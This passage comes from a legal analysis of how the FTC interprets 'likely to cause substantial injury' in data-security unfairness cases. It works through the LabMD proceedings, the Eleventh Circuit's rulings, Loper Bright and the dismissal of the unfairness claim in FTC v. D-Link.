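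Chappell and the staff read one footnote in that decision in opposite ways. The FTC had written there that nobody could derive a usable rule of liability from harm "divorced from any measure of the probability of occurrence." Chappell took this to support requiring a probability. The staff replied that the same footnote calls for a "before-the-fact assessment" of risk and allows indirect evidence when there are no good figures. Both readings are fair. The footnote requires some way of telling a larger risk from a smaller one, but not a percentage.

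From *Wyndham*, the Commissioners took the words "probability and expected size," which are weaker support because guests in that case had already suffered fraud.

Finally, Sheer and colleagues relied on the preventive purpose of Section 5. They quoted a 1938-era House report that described the FTC's power to "prevent" harmful practices, and a 1920 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the agency's aim was "prevention of diseased business conditions, not cure." This purpose is a good reply to anyone who insists on an actual victim, but a weaker reply to the "probable" reading, because stopping an injury that will probably happen is also prevention. Brandeis also described practices "likely to result in public injury," which raises the same question about what "likely" means.

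The staff also disputed Chappell's claim that every earlier case had involved actual harm. In 2008 the FTC had persuaded a federal court to issue a preliminary injunction against CyberSpy, which sold spying software called RemoteSpy. The agency's complaint had alleged that sales of the program were likely to cause substantial harm. The 1973 Philip Morris settlement over free razor blades also concerned a hazard. The FTC had therefore acted against future harm before, but a preliminary injunction and a settlement don't quite contradict Chappell, who was writing about final findings of liability.

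### Which reading fits the statute better

Chappell's reading is the more natural one in everyday English. The Commissioners let the size of the injury reduce the probability that "likely" requires, but a forecaster wouldn't call a storm likely at a one in 100,000 chance because it would do terrible damage. Section 5(n) also deals with the size of an injury elsewhere, in the word "substantial" and in the comparison of costs and benefits.

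The staff replied that dictionaries also define "likely" as "seeming to be true" or "reasonably to be believed or expected." Neither definition helps the staff's argument much. The first is how the word is used in "a likely story," which does not fit "likely to cause." The second still requires a reasonable person to expect the injury, and few people expect something that has a 1% chance of happening.

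Sheer and colleagues made a cleverer argument, which placed the risk under "substantial injury" instead of "likely." According to the 1980 footnote, a significant risk can itself make an injury substantial. On this view, a company that creates such a risk has already caused substantial injury, and "is likely to cause" covers companies that are about to create one. Their example was a debt collector that posts people's names and Social Security numbers online. It causes injury as soon as it posts the list, and it is likely to cause injury while it is still preparing to do so.

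This reading gives both halves of "causes or is likely to cause" a meaning, but it strains the word "injury." Most people would not say that a rotten bridge injured someone who crossed it safely, even though that person was in danger. The reading would also let the FTC act against a company that will probably create a risk, which is two steps removed from anyone getting hurt. Berin Szoka, TechFreedom's president, objected that if "causing" injury includes creating a risk, the words "likely to cause" become meaningless.

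The Commissioners held that a significant risk satisfies the "likely to cause" standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *FTC Holds Medical Laboratory Liable for Allegedly Unfair Data Security Practices* (2016). The staff had offered this reading as an alternative, suggesting that Congress used "likely" as shorthand for the footnote's longer phrase. This reading avoids calling a mere risk an injury, but it depends on the legislative history, since nothing in the enacted text indicates that "likely" is shorthand.

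The "probable" reading also has a serious problem, because it can produce results that Congress is unlikely to have wanted. The highest fraud rate in Van Dyke's surveys was 30.5%. If injury has to be probable for each consumer, a practice that would lead to fraud against that share of consumers would not be "likely" to cause injury, and the FTC would have to wait until the fraud began before it could act.

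A defender of Chappell's reading can reply that injury only has to be probable for consumers as a group. Even at the lowest rate in the surveys, 11.8%, a leak affecting 9,300 people would produce about 1,100 victims. If the FTC had reliable evidence of such a rate, it could meet that standard. When many people each face a separate risk, the two readings often give the same answer, and the main dispute is over the evidence.

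The two readings give different answers when the harm depends on one event. The 1718 file was closer to this kind of case. If no criminal found it, nobody would suffer identity theft, but a single download by a criminal would put all 9,300 patients in danger. If the chance of such a download was 5%, injury was improbable for each patient and for the group. The FTC could not act on that risk under the "probable" reading, but under the "significant risk" reading it could consider the 5% chance together with what thieves might do with thousands of Social Security numbers and medical records.

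The wording of Section 5(n) supports Chappell's reading, while its purpose and the 1980 footnote support the Commissioners'. The Commissioners' reading also makes more sense as a policy for harms that arrive all at once. But a court that starts from the ordinary meaning of the words could reject it, because Congress could have used the footnote's phrase and chose a different one.

### Would every company that holds data be a violator?

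In February 2016, TechFreedom asked the Commissioners for permission to file a brief supporting LabMD (*Motion of TechFreedom for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, Szoka and Struble 2016). Szoka argued that the staff were confusing what is likely with what is possible. He said that no security system is invulnerable, so on the staff's logic "any company that collects user data could be in violation," and the choice of whom to prosecute would be arbitrary and political.

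Szoka also thought such power would do harm. LabMD had gone out of business because of the case, and he claimed that the loss of a competitor made cancer testing more expensive. He thought the FTC should have to prove actual harm or a likelihood of harm by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account is more likely true than not. But this is a standard for proving facts. The FTC could prove by a preponderance that a leak created a 10% risk of fraud, and the judge would still have to decide whether a 10% risk makes fraud "likely."

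In response to the wider charge, the staff said their test had limits. It excluded trivial harms, speculative harms and harms that consumers could avoid. Above all, it excluded practices whose benefits outweighed the harm. A hospital with good security still faces some risk of a breach, but it is not acting unfairly if further protection would cost more than the harm it would prevent. LabMD was in a much worse position, because the staff could point to fixes that cost almost nothing. TechFreedom's claim about "any company" is therefore too broad.

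Its narrower point is harder to answer. Sheer and colleagues wrote that a "showing of unreasonable security itself satisfies Section 5(n)," because unreasonable security causes or is likely to cause injury. Chappell had warned about this result. In a later brief to the Eleventh Circuit, TechFreedom and ICLE, a law and economics think tank, objected that Section 5 "is a consumer protection statute, not a data security rule."

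Suppose a dental practice skips a $500 upgrade that would cut its chance of a breach this year from 2% to 1%. A breach would cost its patients $100,000 in total, so the upgrade would prevent $1,000 in expected losses, and skipping it fails a cost-benefit test. On the "probable" reading, the practice has not acted unfairly, because there is a 98% chance that no breach will occur. If unreasonable security is enough by itself, the practice has broken the law, and so have many other small businesses.

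The Commissioners' test falls somewhere in between, since they required a significant risk. But they set no minimum, so the dentist cannot tell from their opinion whether a 2% chance of a $100,000 loss is significant. "Probable" is also imprecise when nobody knows the true odds, but under Chappell's reading, a company that is sure a breach is improbable would at least know that its practices were not "likely" to cause injury.

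### Exposure as an injury in itself

The Commissioners also found that the exposure of medical data is itself a substantial injury, a finding that does not depend on how "likely" is read. Ropes & Gray reports that they held this harm to be "neither economic nor physical in nature" but still real, and mentioned embarrassment and damage to reputation.

Sheer and colleagues on the FTC staff had argued from privacy law that "the mere disclosure is the harm." Federal law protects health records, and Georgia law restricts the disclosure of HIV test information. Georgia's courts had allowed privacy claims since at least 1930, when parents sued over the distribution of photographs of their dead infant's deformity. In a later case, a Georgia appeals court upheld a jury's award to a person whose HIV status had become public, and said that an invasion of privacy need not damage anyone's reputation.

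The comparison is strongest when someone has read the information. In the HIV case, the patient knew that other people had learned about the illness. LabMD's patients did not know about the leak, and the record showed only that a security company and a researcher had obtained the file. The patients' ignorance does not defeat the claim, because people can lose their privacy without knowing it, as when a stranger secretly reads their diary. But the claim is weaker if nobody reads the information, as with a diary left unopened on a park bench. Tiversa's download made it easier for the Commissioners to find an injury, because at least one outsider had the data.

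Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases*, another law firm's commentary, warned that the FTC might try to extend the principle beyond health information. If it did, many leaks with no known fraud would count as completed injuries, and the agency would not have to predict future harm. The argument does not work for every kind of danger. A patient loses some privacy as soon as a stranger obtains their medical record, but a faulty furnace valve harms no one until it fails.

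The exposure was enough to meet the injury requirement, so the Commissioners could have ruled against LabMD without deciding what "likely" means. Their "significant risk" reading was a second ground for the same result. The Cause of Action Institute's *CoA Institute Submits Comment to FTC* recounts that the Eleventh Circuit invalidated their order in June 2018. The court ruled for a different reason and did not choose between the two readings.

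## LabMD in the Eleventh Circuit: the order struck down

LabMD appealed the Commissioners' decision to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In November 2016 the court put the FTC's order on hold, and the judges doubted that "likely" can describe an injury with a low probability. In June 2018 the court threw the order out because it was too vague to enforce. That decision is binding, but the court discussed what "likely" means only in the 2016 ruling.

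### The 2016 stay

LabMD had asked the judges to stay, or pause, the FTC's order until they decided the appeal. The company had stopped operating in January 2014. It had less than $5,000 in cash, faced a $1 million judgment for ending its lease early and relied on lawyers who worked for free. LabMD blamed the FTC's investigation for its closure, which the FTC disputed, pointing out that the company had been earning a 25% profit margin. LabMD estimated that obeying the order would cost more than $250,000. The FTC disputed that figure too, but postage alone for notifying patients would have cost more than $4,000.

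In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit granted the stay. At the time, courts followed Chevron deference, which required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. This test was fairly easy for an agency to pass, but the judges doubted that the FTC had passed it.

The judges wrote that it was "not clear" that a reasonable reading of Section 5(n) covers intangible harm such as the exposure of the patient file. The FTC's 1980 Policy Statement had said that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and the 1993 Senate report had said much the same. The judges also repeated LabMD's complaint that the harm was "purely conceptual."

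The judges were blunter about "likely." The FTC had consulted four dictionaries. Two defined the word as "reasonably expected" or something close to that, one as "probable," and one as "having a high probability of occurring or being true." The judges accepted that the FTC could reject the "high probability" definition, which LabMD preferred, but they thought "probable" and "reasonably expected" both set a higher threshold than the FTC had. They did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood," and they did not believe such a reading was reasonable.

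The judges clearly rejected the "significant risk" reading, but they gave no percentage and did not say whether injury must be likely for each patient or only for the patients as a group.

The ruling also carries limited weight because the judges did not have to decide whether the FTC was wrong. A company that wants a stay must normally make a strong showing that it will win, but a court may accept a "serious legal question" if the pause would hurt almost nobody and refusing it would do the company irreparable harm. The judges concluded that LabMD had "(at least)" raised such a question. It met the other two conditions because it kept its remaining patient records on an unplugged computer in a locked room and could not recover its compliance costs from the government even if it won.

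They also ruled more than a month before LabMD filed its opening brief in the appeal. The stay was an unpublished ruling, which later judges may find persuasive but do not have to follow. WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD* described the court as "calling into question" the FTC's interpretation, which is roughly accurate.

### The FTC's reply

The *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) denied that the case involved a low probability of harm. It called LabMD's argument a "smokescreen" because the Commissioners had found a "high likelihood of harm." If the likelihood was high, the judges could uphold the decision without considering whether a grave but unlikely injury would also count.

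The lawyers relied partly on a calculation in the Commissioners' opinion, which said that with millions of users on the file-sharing network at any time, even a one in a million chance of a given user downloading the file would lead to many downloads over weeks or months. The arithmetic is sound, because if three million users each had that chance once, we would expect three downloads, and the probability of at least one would be about 95%.

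But the one in a million figure was only an illustration, and a download leads to identity theft only if a thief gets the data. If one downloader in a hundred were a thief, the probability that any thief obtained the file would be about 3%. The lawyers answered that criminals deliberately search these networks for personal data. That makes theft more plausible, but we still don't know how many of the people who might have found this file were criminals.

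As a fallback, the FTC argued that courts should read "likely to cause substantial injury" as a single phrase that covers both the probability of an injury and its size. It drew a comparison to the rules for temporary court orders, under which some courts ask whether a party is "likely to succeed" but accept a weaker case when the party would suffer more from waiting. In a 2015 decision, the Third Circuit had said that the chance of success must be "better than negligible" but need not be "more likely than not."

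This is a good example of a legal test in which "likely" means less than probable. The Eleventh Circuit's own stay is less helpful to the FTC. The judges weighed the strength of LabMD's case against the harm of waiting, but they called the weaker case a "lesser showing" and did not use "likely" to describe it.

The FTC also defended its finding that exposure is an injury in itself. It compared the leak to a trespass, for which a trespasser is liable even if the property owner suffers no tangible damage. Its lawyers argued that the injury could hardly be "emotional", because LabMD's patients did not know about the leak and so had felt no emotion about it. They also cited a 1988 case in which the Eleventh Circuit had upheld the FTC's action against Orkin, a pest control company that had broken fixed-price contracts. In that case, the FTC had counted the "intangible loss of the certainty" of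 a fixed price as only part of the injury to Orkin's customers.

LabMD had also raised an objection that matters for dangers that pass without hurting anyone. It argued that because Section 5(n) uses the present tense, "is likely to cause," the FTC could not rely on a risk that had ended when the company removed LimeWire in 2008. The FTC replied that another part of Section 5 allows it to act against a company that "has been or is using" an unfair practice. The FTC had the better argument, but the court never ruled on the issue.

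The FTC's lawyers spent only about two pages on LabMD's complaint that the order was vague, the issue that decided the appeal. They said LabMD had given up this argument by not raising it before the Commissioners, and that the order was in any case "very specific."

### An order that forbade nothing

The Commissioners had ordered LabMD to set up a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. The order listed five elements, such as identifying risks and adding safeguards to control them. It was to last at least until 2036, and a court could impose a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation or for each day that a violation continued.

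Judge Gerald Tjoflat wrote in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) that such severe penalties require clear commands. The Supreme Court had said in 1965 that the prohibitions in an FTC order should be "clear and precise," and a federal rule requires injunctions to describe "in reasonable detail" what they forbid or require. In Tjoflat's view, the LabMD order contained "no prohibitions" and instead required the company to replace its whole security program with one that met "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness."

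Tjoflat traced the problem to the FTC's complaint. If the agency had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs, and a court could easily have enforced that order. Instead, the FTC used LimeWire as an "entry point" to challenge LabMD's data security as a whole.

To show why the order was unenforceable, Tjoflat imagined that a district court had issued it as an injunction and that the FTC was asking the court to hold LabMD in contempt for disobeying it. His example used an unnamed security measure, "x," which could be software that detects intruders. The FTC tells the judge that LabMD's program is not "reasonably designed" because it lacks x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does.

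The judge looks at the order to see which expert is right. The order does not mention intrusion detection and gives the judge no way to choose between the experts. The FTC loses because it has to prove a violation by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard.

The judge could side with the FTC and tell LabMD to install the software, but that would add a new term to the order at a hearing meant only to determine whether LabMD broke the existing ones. The FTC might then return and demand another measure, "y," and later "z." Tjoflat wrote that it would be as if the FTC were LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer. He concluded that Congress could not have envisioned such a scheme, and the court vacated the order.

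The example is convincing for measures on which experts disagree, but less so for obvious failures. If LabMD had let an employee keep the password "labmd" for another seven years, it would have struggled to find a qualified expert to defend that. Juries also routinely decide whether drivers and doctors behaved reasonably. But a negligence verdict makes people pay for harm they have caused, while contempt punishes them for disobeying a command, so it is fair to insist that they could tell in advance what the command was.

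The FTC worded its order broadly because security threats change, and a list of measures drawn up in 2016 would be badly out of date by 2036. The Wyndham settlement had partly avoided this problem by relying on the card industry's security standard, which is more definite than "reasonable" and which the industry can update. After losing to LabMD, the FTC kept requiring comprehensive security programs, but from 2019 its settlements also listed specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption.

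In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld a much more specific order in *FTC v. Corpay*, which did not involve data security. Corpay sold fuel cards to businesses and had charged them fees they had not knowingly agreed to. A district court barred it from hiding fee disclosures behind hyperlinks, required it to make online disclosures "unavoidable," and told it to get separate consent for each charge. A judge can check most of this by going through the sign-up process. Corpay objected that the restrictions were unnecessary, but the appeals judges said the company's record of illegal conduct justified going beyond the legal minimum.

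They also noted that an injunction must be "narrowly tailored" to the violations the FTC has proved. Tailoring an order is easier after an injury, when investigators can trace what went wrong. Before an injury, the FTC may know that a company is careless without knowing which careless act will hurt someone. It would face the same problem in writing an order against an AI developer.

### What the 2018 decision left open

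Tjoflat wrote that LabMD had given several grounds for setting aside the order but that the court was addressing only one, whether the order was enforceable. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence had "invaded consumers' right of privacy" and was therefore unfair.

Even this assumption concerned only the exposure of the patient file, an injury that the Commissioners said had already occurred, and not future harm. Tjoflat mentioned their other finding, that the exposure was likely to cause substantial injury, only when he summarized the history of the case. He also mentioned the stay only in that summary, and he neither endorsed nor withdrew what the judges had written in 2016.

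The decision therefore did not settle whether "likely" means "probable," whether a very grave injury can make up for low odds, or whether the exposure of medical data is itself a substantial injury. The FTC can still cite the Commissioners' 2016 opinion as its own view of these questions, but the court vacated the order that rested on it.

### The "well-established" policy requirement

Tjoflat wrote that substantial injury is not enough to make a practice unfair, and that the practice must also violate a "well-established" policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. This condition, which he took from the 1980 Policy Statement, might have made it much harder for the FTC to act before anyone is hurt. A sentence in Section 5(n) bars the FTC from using public policy as a "primary basis" for finding a practice unfair, but Tjoflat considered it ambiguous and did not think it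 allowed the FTC to sue over injury alone.

Judge Tjoflat thought the FTC was relying on the law of negligence in LabMD's case. But negligence law generally compensates people who have already suffered harm. The definition he quoted makes a person liable for "an invasion of an interest of another," so a careless company that has not yet hurt anyone has not committed negligence in this sense. If the FTC had to show every element of negligence, it could hardly ever rely on the statute's words "is likely to cause." The agency could have answered that it was borrowing only the standard of care, not the requirement of harm. Tjoflat did not say whether it could do that.

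This condition was dictum, since the court threw out the order for a different reason, and the Eleventh Circuit has now rejected it. Corpay had argued that the FTC could not call its fees unfair without pointing to a well-established policy. Judge Robin Rosenbaum replied that the passage in LabMD was dictum and "also incorrect." Section 5(n) makes the three conditions on injury mandatory, because a practice is not unfair "unless" it meets them, but it provides only that the FTC "may" consider public policies.

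Rosenbaum also rejected Corpay's argument because the company had itself proposed the ordinary three-part test in the lower court, and because its fees violated well-established principles of contract law anyway. Since these other reasons were enough to defeat Corpay, a future defendant could try to dismiss her reading of Section 5(n) as dictum too. That would be difficult because the Eleventh Circuit usually treats each independent reason for a result as binding.

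Within a week, the FTC's staff cited the ruling in *Complaint Counsel's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) against Caremark, Express Scripts, OptumRx and related companies. The companies had relied on the LabMD passage in asking the Commissioners to dismiss an unfairness case.

The judges in *Corpay* did not clarify how likely an injury must be, because the customers had already paid the fees and there was no future harm to assess. No other appellate decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to answer the question.

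The judges noted that courts disagree about when the FTC can sue a company directly in federal court because it "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The Third Circuit requires existing or impending conduct, while the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have allowed cases over past conduct that is likely to recur. The Eleventh Circuit declined to choose between these approaches. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the FTC may be unable to bring such a lawsuit against a company that ends a dangerous practice before anyone is hurt. The FTC could still bring a case in its own tribunal, where the law covers a company that "has been" using an unfair practice.

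### Loper Bright and the meaning of "likely"

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled Chevron deference in *Loper Bright*. Its central holding is that courts "must exercise their independent judgment" about whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority (quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron*). Courts may no longer defer to an agency "simply because a statute is ambiguous" (quoted in *Supreme Court overturns Chevron*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells).

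The FTC rarely relied on Chevron, according to ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy. But in LabMD, the agency told the Eleventh Circuit that its reading of Section 5(n) deserved deference as long as it was "permissible." Today it would have to persuade the judges that the "significant risk" reading is the best one. That would be hard, because the court's judges doubted in 2016 that the reading was even reasonable. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that interpretations courts had already upheld under Chevron remain in effect, but the Eleventh Circuit never upheld this one.

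The FTC may still have wide discretion over other parts of the unfairness test. *How much deference must courts give federal consumer protection agency determinations*, a post on the blog of the consumer group Public Citizen, points out that under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect a statute that gives an agency discretion. The post compares "unfair" to "appropriate" and "reasonable," which the Supreme Court cited as terms that leave agencies flexibility. It concludes that courts should still defer "a lot" when the FTC decides that a practice is unfair.

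This argument is strong for the word "unfair" but not for "likely," because "likely" helps set the limit of the FTC's authority in Section 5(n), and under *Loper Bright* judges determine that limit for themselves. Public Citizen accepts that a court would have to check the three conditions on injury before deferring to the FTC on the rest.

Judges may still find the FTC's view persuasive. JD Supra's *The Chevron Decision Will Create Some Challenges for FTC Law Enforcement* explains that an older doctrine, Skidmore, allows them to respect an agency's "experience and informed judgment" without being bound by it. The FTC can say that it has treated a significant risk as a substantial injury since 1980, well before Congress wrote Section 5(n). But according to the article, *Loper Bright* will probably matter most when the agency develops new theories of unfairness, and a case about a kind of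 harm that has never occurred could easily seem to rest on a new theory.

A judge who interprets "likely" afresh might also look at how the FTC uses the word in deception cases. Chappell, the FTC's administrative law judge, had supported the "probable" reading by noting that a deceptive statement must be "likely to mislead." But an advertisement can meet that test even if most people see through it. Chappell later found that Intuit's advertisements for "free" TurboTax software were likely to mislead "a significant minority of consumers," according to the Fifth Circuit (2026).

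By analogy with an advertisement that fools only a minority of its viewers, an injury could be "likely" under Section 5(n) even if each consumer will probably escape it. But such an advertisement is almost certain to fool someone, so the analogy does not extend to a single event that will probably never happen.

The TurboTax case may also affect who gets to interpret "likely" first. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Constitution does not allow the FTC to try deceptive advertising claims in its own tribunal. In *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026), the law firm Covington notes that the ruling does not cover unfairness claims and binds only courts in that circuit, but expects other companies to try to extend it. If they succeed, the FTC will have to bring unfairness cases in federal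 court from the start, and the Commissioners will no longer be able to replace a trial judge's reading of "likely" with their own, as they did with Chappell's in 2016.

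## FTC v. D-Link: security flaws with no known victim

On January 5, 2017, eight weeks after the Eleventh Circuit put the LabMD order on hold, the FTC sued D-Link over security flaws in its routers and internet-connected cameras. In LabMD, the agency could show that a file of patient data had leaked, but its complaint against D-Link identified no customer whose data had been stolen or whose camera had been taken over. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim that September, and the parties settled the rest of the case in 2019.

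### TRENDnet and ASUS

The FTC had already settled two similar cases, and in both of them hackers had broken into customers' devices.

TRENDnet sold cameras for monitoring homes and babies. According to the FTC, faulty software let anyone with a camera's internet address watch its video. In January 2012 a hacker exploited the flaw and made it public. Hackers then posted links to live video from nearly 700 cameras, which showed babies asleep in their cribs and adults going about their day. Under its 2013 settlement, TRENDnet had to stop misrepresenting its security, set up a security program and have outsiders assess it every two years for 20 years.

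The ASUS case, settled in 2016, concerned routers that all came with "admin" as both the user name and the password. The FTC alleged that in February 2014, hackers used readily available tools to get into storage devices that more than 12,900 customers had connected to their routers. In April 2015 a malware researcher discovered that attackers were also changing the routers' settings to take control of people's web traffic. ASUS agreed to a security program with 20 years of independent audits, and to notify customers about software updates.

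Both cases ended in consent orders. The FTC did not have to predict the intrusions, because they had already happened.

### The complaint against D-Link

According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Corporation et al* (2017), D-Link had failed to protect its devices against well-known and easily preventable flaws. Some camera software had a built-in login that users could not remove, and attackers could take control of some devices remotely. The digital key that identified software as D-Link's was on a public website for about six months. D-Link's mobile app stored passwords in readable text.

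The complaint then described what an attacker could do, such as send people to a fake banking site, copy their tax returns or watch their children through a camera. It called the risk "significant," the word used in the FTC's 1980 footnote. Only one sentence concerned actual attacks. It cited unspecified press reports that attackers had compromised D-Link devices and made them part of botnets, which are large networks of infected computers.

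The complaint contained one count of unfairness and five of deception. The Commissioners approved it two to one, with Maureen Ohlhausen voting against it. By early February she was acting chairwoman, and she said in a speech that the agency should focus on "objective, concrete harms such as monetary injury and unwarranted health and safety risks."

D-Link Systems (2017), the company's US subsidiary, quoted that speech in a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. It wrote that "could" does not mean "did." It suspected that the press reports were about botnets in Europe and devices that other businesses had made and sold there. It also pointed out that the FTC's only example of unfairness without actual harm was the 1973 Philip Morris settlement over free razor blades.

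### "A mere possibility of injury at best"

In his *Order re Motion to Dismiss* of September 19, 2017, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first rejected D-Link's broader objections. He agreed with earlier courts that the FTC has authority over data security. He also held that the agency did not have to issue standards before it sued, because doing so would be "impractical" in such a new and fast-changing area.

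D-Link had also argued that the complaint described only past risks, while Section 5(n) is written in the present tense. Donato replied that "have failed" in the complaint describes a continuing failure, just as "I have served as a federal judge since 2014" does not mean he has stopped. He therefore did not have to decide whether a practice can be unfair because of a past danger, a question LabMD had also raised.

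But D-Link won on injury. To survive a motion to dismiss, a complaint needs enough facts to make its claim plausible. Donato noted that the FTC had not identified one incident of anyone misusing a customer's information or breaking into a camera, or of a customer suffering "even simple annoyance and inconvenience." He said the FTC's remaining statements, about what attackers could do, made out "a mere possibility of injury at best." On these facts it was "just as possible" that the devices were not likely to cause substantial harm.

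Donato found the lack of facts "all the more striking" because the FTC said that it had investigated thoroughly and that the devices had been flawed in these ways since 2011. He contrasted the complaint with the one against Wyndham, which alleged actual fraud.

Donato did not say how probable an injury must be, or whether a grave harm could make up for a low probability. D-Link had relied on the Eleventh Circuit's stay in LabMD, but he cited neither the stay nor the Commissioners' decision. WSGR Data Advisor (2017), a law firm's newsletter, suggested that the ruling may not conflict with the Commissioners' "significant risk" reading. The Commissioners had a full record with expert evidence, while Donato had only a complaint. The newsletter's view is reasonable, because a bare possibility of injury fails under either reading of "likely," and the FTC can't make a risk significant by calling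 it significant.

But the complaint was stronger than Donato's summary. It alleged that thousands of devices were vulnerable, that the flaws were widely known, and that attackers could find and exploit the devices in a few simple steps. These allegations bear on how likely an attack is, since criminals are more likely to attempt an easy one. A judge who openly applied the "significant risk" reading might have let the claim go ahead.

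Donato also did not discuss the press reports. The FTC was partly to blame, because it alleged that the press had reported attacks but did not allege that the attacks had happened. Even taken as true, that allegation established only that the reports existed.

### What years without a known incident prove

Donato knew only that the FTC had not identified anyone who had been hurt. If thousands of households use a device for six years and nobody gets hurt, the device is probably fairly safe, but the complaint alleged that victims might not notice an attack. It said attackers could often work covertly, so that "consumers would have no reason to know that an attack was ongoing." Donato did not respond to this allegation.

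As with the search for victims in LabMD, a lack of known incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred when incidents are more likely to come to light. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that hackers have been breaking into a certain router. If there were a 90% chance that someone would have noticed and reported the break-ins, the lack of reports should lower the expert's estimate to about 9%. If that chance were only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

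Some of the harms the FTC feared would be hard to detect. People who lose money through a fake banking site will notice the loss but may never trace it to their router. People may not notice a stranger watching them through their camera. The public learned about the TRENDnet flaw because a hacker publicized it, and a voyeur who kept quiet might have gone on watching. Botnets are easier to detect because security researchers look for them.

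The Cause of Action Institute's *The D-Link Systems' Consent Order Explained*, a collection of statements by D-Link's lawyers, includes a claim that there was no evidence of a breach harming any consumer in the company's 30-year history. This lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that D-Link could find out about breaches in its customers' homes.

A clean record can mislead even if every incident would come to light. The FTC dated TRENDnet's security failures to at least April 2010, about 21 months before the hacker exposed the flaw. A judge looking at TRENDnet in late 2011 might have seen no known incidents either.

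Or suppose the danger is a single mass attack on every vulnerable router, with a 10% chance of happening each year. The chance of six years passing without an attack would be 53%. If the annual chance were 50%, it would be less than 2%. Six years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against a very high risk but weak evidence against a 10% one. This matters most on the "significant risk" reading, which might treat a 10% chance of grave harm as enough.

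D-Link had a good reply, which is that the FTC bears the burden of alleging facts. Covert attacks could explain why there are no known victims, but that possibility doesn't show that there are unknown ones. If the FTC could always answer a lack of known victims by saying that attacks are hard to detect, it could bring an unfairness claim over almost any software flaw, and no amount of safe use would count against the claim.

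The FTC could also have strengthened its complaint by naming the press reports and the D-Link products that attackers had compromised. It could have used the ASUS case to estimate the risk. Hackers in that case had reached more than 12,900 customers' storage devices, out of hundreds of thousands of consumers whose home networks were at risk. That is a small share, but it would have been evidence that router flaws lead to many actual break-ins. The FTC mentioned ASUS and TRENDnet in its press release about D-Link but left them out of the complaint's description of the risk.

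Donato therefore had good grounds for asking the FTC for more, but the lack of known victims since 2011 was a weaker reason than he suggested. He should at least have asked how anyone would have known about an attack.

### Paying for security that was not there

Donato suggested another way to show injury. If the FTC had tied its unfairness claim to D-Link's advertising, he wrote, it "might have had a more colorable injury element." Buying a device that is not reasonably secure, "let alone as secure as advertised," would probably be "in the ballpark" of a substantial injury, especially if many people had bought one. But the FTC had told him that its unfairness claim did not depend on anything D-Link had said to customers.

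On this theory, consumers are injured when they buy the product. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for a router that would sell for $80 if buyers knew about its flaws. Each loses $20, and together they lose $2 million, even if no hacker ever attacks. The FTC would not have to show that an attack is likely, because the practice has already caused an injury.

The theory still requires an estimate of risk. The $20 depends partly on how likely informed buyers think an attack is and how much it would cost them. If the chance of an attack is tiny, they may pay almost the full price, leaving almost no loss. The FTC could estimate the price difference from surveys or the prices of rival products, which may be easier than predicting what hackers will do.

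The FTC would also have to show that customers did not get what they paid for. That is fairly easy if the company advertised "advanced network security," but the price of a very cheap router sold without any promises may already reflect its poor security. Donato's "let alone" suggests that buyers are entitled to reasonable security even without a promise, but he did not explain why.

The overpayment theory also covers only people who bought the product. D-Link's flaws could affect people who used a café's router or visited a home with a camera, and they had paid D-Link nothing. Buyers can overpay by at most the price of the device, but a criminal who gets into their bank account could take far more. An unfairness claim based on overpayment might therefore survive a motion to dismiss but leave out most of the harm that worried the FTC.

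Donato's remarks about overpayment are dictum, since the FTC had not made the argument and he dismissed its claim anyway.

### The deception claims and the settlement

Donato let three of the five deception counts go ahead. They concerned D-Link's published policy on security problems, its claims about the security of its routers, and the set-up screens for its cameras. He dismissed the other two because they lacked the detail that courts require in fraud-like claims, such as when the company made the statements. One of these relied on a camera brochure with the word "SECURITY" at the bottom. Because D-Link was selling the device as a home security camera, Donato did not think the word would lead a reasonable customer to believe that hackers could not get in.

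He gave the FTC until October 20, 2017, to amend its complaint, but the agency did not plead unfairness again. One possible reason is that the deception claims required no separate proof of injury. Another is that Ohlhausen, who had voted against the case, was by then running the agency, as WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* notes.

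The lack of known victims remained an issue even in the deception case. In September 2018, both sides asked Donato to rule in their favor without a trial. The FTC argued that D-Link knew about the flaws and "sold and marketed these devices as secure anyway," as JD Supra reported. D-Link called the claims "expert conjecture" and said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised its devices or that any identifiable customer had been deceived. In November, Donato denied both requests because he found "a panoply of genuine disputes of material fact" (quoted by Wilson Sonsini). Swift (2018) reported in *D-Link, FTC headed to court in January over data security dispute* that the case was on track for trial.

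The two sides settled instead, filing a proposed order on July 2, 2019, which the court approved on August 6. D-Link agreed to maintain a software security program for 20 years. The program includes working out how attackers might get in, checking code before each release and sending automatic updates to devices set up to receive them. Outside assessors must review it every two years for 10 years. According to the FTC, D-Link will count as complying with the program requirement if an assessor certifies that the company meets an international standard for secure product development.

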